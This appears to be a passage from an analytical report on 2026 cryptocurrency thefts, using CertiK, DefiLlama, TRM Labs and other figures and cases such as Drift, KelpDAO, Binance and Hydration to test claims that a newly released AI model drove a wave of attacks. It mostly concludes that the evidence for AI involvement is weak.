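Crypto users were already nervous in June because of April's thefts. Cointelegraph put April's losses at $629.7 million, the highest since February 2025, and said analysts linked them to AI. The Defiant (2026), using figures from the data site DefiLlama, reported that 28 thefts took $635.2 million. DefiLlama had never counted so many thefts in a month, and the previous record, set in March, was 15. But two thefts accounted for 91% of the money, and the other 26 took about $57 million in total.

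TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) blames North Korean groups for both large thefts. The first, on 1 April, took $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. People working for the thieves had met Drift's employees in person over several months. The thieves then got members of the council that controlled the protocol to sign transactions in advance without understanding their purpose. Drift had also just removed a delay that might have given it time to react.

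The second theft, on 18 April, took about $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. KelpDAO relied on a single outside verifier to confirm each transfer, although the bridge software allowed several. The thieves tampered with servers that supplied the verifier's data, so the verifier approved a transfer it should have rejected. Both thefts involved weaknesses in how people ran a protocol, as Egorov had warned, more than errors in a contract's code.

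The evidence linking the thefts to AI is much weaker than the headlines suggested. TRM Labs wrote that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Korean groups were using AI to research targets and deceive staff. It based the speculation on how precise the attacks had become, and mentioned no recovered prompts, code or accounts. By 15 May, Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) was citing TRM Labs for the stronger claim that the attackers "appear to have used" AI to select targets and design exploits. The Next Web (2026) attributed the same belief to "cybersecurity experts".

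TRM Labs may have learned more in those weeks. The suspicion is also reasonable, since AI models are good at research and at writing persuasive messages. But a well-funded group that spends months meeting its victims could have carried out the theft without AI. Fable 5 played no part because it was not yet public. The Drift theft happened six days before Anthropic announced even the restricted Mythos Preview.

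### How many thefts followed the release?

CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) covers the months before and after the release in one series. CertiK audits smart contracts, so it benefits when people worry about theft, but any resulting bias should affect all the months alike. The dashboard's adjusted losses exclude stolen money that was frozen or returned.

The dashboard's November figures stop on the 21st, so the table's full-month figures are based on *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026). The incident count is one Rivas took from CertiK, and the loss is calculated from the 93.4% fall since October that he reports.

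| Month of 2026 | Adjusted losses | Incidents | Incidents in the same month of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $411.1 million | 56 | 104 |
| February | $48.7 million | 52 | 70 |
| March | $141.4 million | 78 | 76 |
| April | $569.7 million | 73 | 68 |
| May | $65.7 million | 72 | 57 |
| June | $88.3 million | 78 | 52 |
| July | $264.7 million | 75 | 50 |
| August | $125.7 million | 84 | 66 |
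| September | $488.2 million | 96 | 64 |
| October | $3.72 billion | 96 | 58 |
| November | about $245 million | 63 | 69 |

CertiK counted an average of 82 incidents a month from June to November, compared with 66 from January to May. Most of that difference comes from a quiet January and February. The increase over the March to May average of 74 is about 10%. Incidents from June to November rose more sharply against the same months of 2025, by 37%, but no month of 2026 matched the 104 incidents of January 2025.

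These counts are also rough. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026), its report on the first half of the year, counted 344 incidents, while the dashboard now has 409 for the same months. CertiK may have added thefts it learned of later, or the dashboard may include more kinds of incident. October's 96 incidents include 12 cases of phishing, one physical attack and five threats that caused no losses.

Other firms disagree on whether thefts rose or fell from one month to the next. Between October and November, CertiK's count fell by a third, while the security firm PeckShield's rose from 56 major hacks, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026), to 64, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). In April, DefiLlama's count nearly doubled while CertiK's fell slightly. Given these differences, a 10% increase in one firm's count is too small to mean much.

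Fortune (2026) reported that TRM Labs counted 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier half-year. Losses totaled about $972 million, less than half the $2.3 billion of a year earlier. Dedic had predicted roughly this pattern of more frequent but smaller thefts. However, Fable 5 was available for only about three days of that period, so if AI caused the record number of incidents, thieves were mostly using other models.

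### Which kinds of attack cost the most?

No public source seems to divide the thefts in every month since June into contract flaws, stolen keys and compromised suppliers. CertiK's categories come closest for October and November, but they don't list suppliers separately. The totals below include any money that was later frozen or returned.

| CertiK's category | October | November |
|---|---|---|
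| Exploits | $6.41 billion, 49 incidents | $21.5 million, 34 incidents |
| Wallet compromises | $150.8 million, 19 incidents | $207.6 million, 11 incidents |
| Stolen private keys | $14.1 million, 6 incidents | $22.1 million, 6 incidents |

October's figure for exploits is misleading because it must include the Binance theft, in which the thieves got in by deceiving staff. No other category is large enough to include that theft. A reader who took "exploit" to mean "contract flaw" would wrongly conclude that contract flaws caused 97% of the month's losses. The 48 exploits other than Binance took roughly $100 million in total.

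Rivas calculated that the average wallet compromise in November cost nearly 30 times as much as the average exploit. Half of the month's total losses, $133 million, came from the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, in a theft that could only be counted as a wallet compromise. According to CoinLab, the attackers entered through a service provider, moved money out of the bank's own account and converted it into crypto. Without that case, the other ten wallet compromises averaged about $7.5 million, or 12 times the average exploit, so Egorov's argument still holds by a smaller margin.

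Figures for the year through November show the same effect. *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026), a Basis Desk article that the site labels as AI-generated, reports totals from Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for crypto projects. Immunefi counted $8.84 billion in losses over 377 incidents and attributed $7.3 billion (83%) to breaches of infrastructure and private keys. Without Binance, that share falls to about 40%, or $1 billion out of $2.5 billion. The headline implies losses of about $3 billion the year before, so without Binance the near-tripling disappears too.

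June's smaller thefts had varied causes. Halborn (2026) lists $2.1 million stolen from an old Thetanuts Finance vault whose code contained arithmetic errors, and $2.4 million stolen from users of the SecondFi wallet through a flaw in the code that created the wallets. A trading bot lost $7.5 million after thieves tricked it into granting token approvals. Another $1.1 million was lost because a token's owner had maliciously changed a setting before giving up control. The Humanity Protocol theft, which used stolen keys, was larger than these four combined.

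The Thetanuts theft is the closest of these to Dedic's forecast, since it involved an outdated contract that still held money. But the flaw alone does not show whether the thief used AI to find it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports Binance's account that the breach began in June and spread through September and October until the thieves reached the systems of developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. They used a sham interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026).

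The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that TRM Labs had connected to the KelpDAO theft. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to the victim, and that the other steps needed no AI. By his account, the tool was another system for the thieves to take over, which is a different danger from a model that finds flaws for them.

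This breach is the strongest support for Egorov's forecast, since the thieves relied on a deceived employee and tampered software. It began in June, the month of Fable 5's release, but no public account connects the two.

Most of the June advice would not have helped Binance's customers. Revoking approvals has no effect on coins that an exchange holds, and only people who had moved their coins to their own wallets were safe from the theft. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the exchange had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Coldcard owners, who had followed the usual advice to hold their own keys, had no company with billions in reserve to repay them.

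### Magic Eden and the advice to revoke approvals

On 25 September, thieves stole from users of Magic Eden, a marketplace for NFTs (unique tokens that usually represent artwork or collectibles), according to White in *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH*. They exploited a flaw in a payment processor that Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024. The theft is a direct test of the advice to revoke old approvals, because the affected marketplace had closed earlier in 2026 but its former users' approvals still worked.

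The thieves took more than 300 NFTs and then 660 wETH (a token version of Ethereum's currency) worth about $1.78 million. A blockchain researcher known as 0xQuit led a rescue that took control of another 23,155 NFTs before thieves could. He valued them at more than $5.7 million and said their owners would get them back once they revoked the permissions.

Anyone who had revoked every old approval in June would have lost nothing, so Dedic's advice was good whichever model, if any, the thieves used. But people who meant to follow it may have missed this approval, because it belonged to a processor whose name they might not have recognised.

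### Hydration and the risk of leaving money in a protocol

On 3 December, a thief took about $2.23 million from Hydration, a DeFi service in the Polkadot group of blockchains. As White explains in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, the thief forged an update from the outside service that supplied Hydration's prices. Hydration then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars and let the thief borrow against it. Its operators paused the network and offered the thief a 10% reward for returning the money.

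Withdrawing was the only step advised in June that would have protected money deposited in Hydration. The case also counts against Egorov's view that short contracts leave a stronger model few weaknesses to find, because the weakness was in the connection between the lender and its source of prices.

White records three similar thefts in the same two weeks. A thief used a flaw in ApeChain, a gaming blockchain, to inflate a balance and took about $9.87 million. Pots Money lost $5.71 million when an account with control over the protocol created a billion new tokens and sold them. Fusionist, a gaming project, lost an estimated $1.87 million through its bridge.

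Four thefts from lesser-known projects in a fortnight fit Dedic's forecast. But they are fairly ordinary for crypto, and the Pots Money thief may have stolen a key or been an insider rather than exploited a flaw in the code.

### Did users act on the June warnings?

There is no good evidence that a wave of crypto thefts followed. Press reports of the warnings also gave no figures for withdrawals or revoked approvals, so it is unclear from them whether thousands of people moved their money or almost none did.

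After the KelpDAO theft in April, users withdrew $9 billion in two days from Aave, a large lending protocol, according to The Next Web. No source describes a comparable rush in June. In April, users were responding to a theft that had already happened and might have left Aave with bad loans, which is much more pressing than a warning about what an AI model might do later.

The Magic Eden case suggests that many people did not follow the advice to revoke approvals. More than three months after the warnings, the owners of over 23,000 NFTs still had active approvals for a service they no longer used. Some had probably never seen the warnings, and others may have abandoned their wallets. The figure leaves out everyone who revoked their approvals in time, so it does not show what share of users took the advice.

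### Why the totals cannot settle the argument

The totals depend mostly on a few very large thefts. By PeckShield's count, the ten largest made up 92.3% of the $8.6 billion that thieves had taken by the end of October, and the Binance theft alone made up nearly three quarters. If Binance's staff had spotted the sham interview, 2026 would look like a fairly good year, even though AI models would be just as capable.

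Token prices also distort the figures. White's dollar values imply that one ether was worth about $2,700 at the time of the Magic Eden theft and $1,570 at the time of the Hydration theft. A thief who took 1,000 ether on each date would add $2.7 million to September's losses but only $1.57 million to December's. Falling prices also reduce the dollar value of deposits, so a drop in the money held in DeFi would not prove that users had withdrawn anything.

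Thefts can also happen long after the work that made them possible. The Binance thieves took more than four months, so October's total partly reflects what they could do in June. A thief who used an AI model to find a flaw this autumn might not have exploited it yet.

Attackers rarely reveal their tools. The clearest suspicion of AI use in a large theft after the release concerns Coldcard, but its maker did not name a model. AI also helps defenders. Immunefi credited it with helping researchers find 37 critical flaws in November, and thefts prevented by fixing flaws in time don't appear in the totals. A steady number of thefts could therefore mean that AI changed little, or that attackers and defenders both improved.

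Fable 5 was offline for most of June and filtered throughout, so the totals are a poor test of its effect. CertiK's count did not consistently rise when Anthropic relaxed the filters. It rose from 75 in July to 96 in September, while Anthropic was starting to let the public search source code for flaws, but fell to 63 in November, when Anthropic relaxed the filters again.
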